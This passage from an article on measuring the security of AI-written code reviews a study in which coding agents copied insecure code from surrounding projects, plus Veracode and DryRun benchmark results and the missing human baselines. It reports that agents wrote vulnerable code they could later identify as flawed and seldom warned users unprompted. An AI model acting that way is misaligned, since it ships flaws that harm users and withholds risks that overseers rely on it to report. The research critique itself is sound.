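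The five agents ran on GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On average, the share of secure attempts was 35.4 percentage points lower beside insecure code. The gap ranged from 25 points to 49 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the project's style, the gaps grew to 39–55 points. Warnings about existing bugs or a general security reminder reduced the gaps to 11–32 points.

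The effect was much smaller when the agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. Three agents did 96 such tasks. Compared with an otherwise empty project, the presence of insecure applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and the presence of secure ones raised it by 4.4. Existing applications whose flaws couldn't occur in the new one made little difference.

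The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the flaws. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review vulnerable code they had just written for the C and C++ tasks, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. Agents rarely warned the user unprompted: three of the five never did, and the one that did so most often gave a warning in 11.8% of its vulnerable attempts.

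The 35-point gap is probably larger than it would be in everyday work, because the researchers picked places that had a known vulnerability and similar code nearby that the agent could copy. They also had no human group, and people copy existing code too.

Comparing agents and people within one repository may still be unfair. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of its attempts beside secure code and 58% beside insecure code. If people failed 30% of the same tasks in both settings (an invented figure), the agent-to-human ratio of failure rates would be 0.3 beside secure code and 1.9 beside insecure code. An average for the whole repository would depend mostly on where the agent happened to work. Researchers should therefore also report whether the ratio changes with the quality of the existing code.

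Agents and people can also affect each other's vulnerability rates by copying flaws. If an agent repeats a person's old mistake, the new vulnerability correctly counts against the agent, although the same agent might have written secure code in a better project. If people later copy flaws from agents, the human rate rises. Assigning tasks at random within the project wouldn't prevent this, because every merged change becomes part of the code that both groups see next. Researchers could avoid it by starting each task from the same frozen copy of the project, as Sun and colleagues did.

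### Pass rates without a human group

The most widely quoted figures come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. Its test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. A model completes a function without any instruction about security, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result. The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) gave an average pass rate of 56%, and GPT-5.5 had the highest rate at 68%.

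That average doesn't show whether the models did worse than people would, because no people did the tasks. The models' 44% failure rate would be 2.2 times the human rate if developers passed 80% of the tasks, but about a quarter lower than the human rate if developers passed only 40%. The 44% also can't be compared with human rates per commit, because Veracode designed every task so that an insecure answer was possible, whereas many ordinary commits touch nothing related to security.

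The type of flaw matters more than the model. The July pass rates were 87% for cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, but 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser, and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's log. The average would have been higher with fewer log injection tasks. People might also do badly on those tasks.

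By late October the average had risen to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%, according to Veracode (2026). Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, so the best score has risen by only one point, which is less than one task out of 80. The company nevertheless gives the previous high as 68%.

*AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) also found that Veracode's October averages are inconsistent. The headline pass rate is 62%, but the pass rates for the four types of flaw average 50.4%, and Veracode doesn't explain the difference. The July figures are inconsistent too, with the same four averaging 49%. The breakdowns may include older models that the headline leaves out. Veracode also tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so part of the rise could come from the change in which models were tested.

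DryRun Security, another company that sells security tools, had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini build two complete applications, using models that are no longer current. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability, as judged by DryRun's own tool. The web application started with nine issues and ended with 13 in Claude's version, 11 in Gemini's and eight in Codex's. The test didn't include human teams building the same applications from the same specifications.

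Adding people to one of these tests and comparing them with agents would take far fewer attempts than comparing the two on ordinary commits, because failures on these tests are common. By the sample-size formula used earlier, distinguishing a human failure rate of 40% from an agent rate of 60% takes about 94 attempts per group, compared with about 15,600 in the ordinary-commit example. Clustering by person and by task would raise the 94 somewhat.

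The tasks also have to be short enough for volunteers to finish. In LSCBench, the median task that rebuilds part of a project replaces 2,480 lines, which could take a person weeks. The median is 94 lines for tasks that fill in functions, so those would be a more practical place to start.
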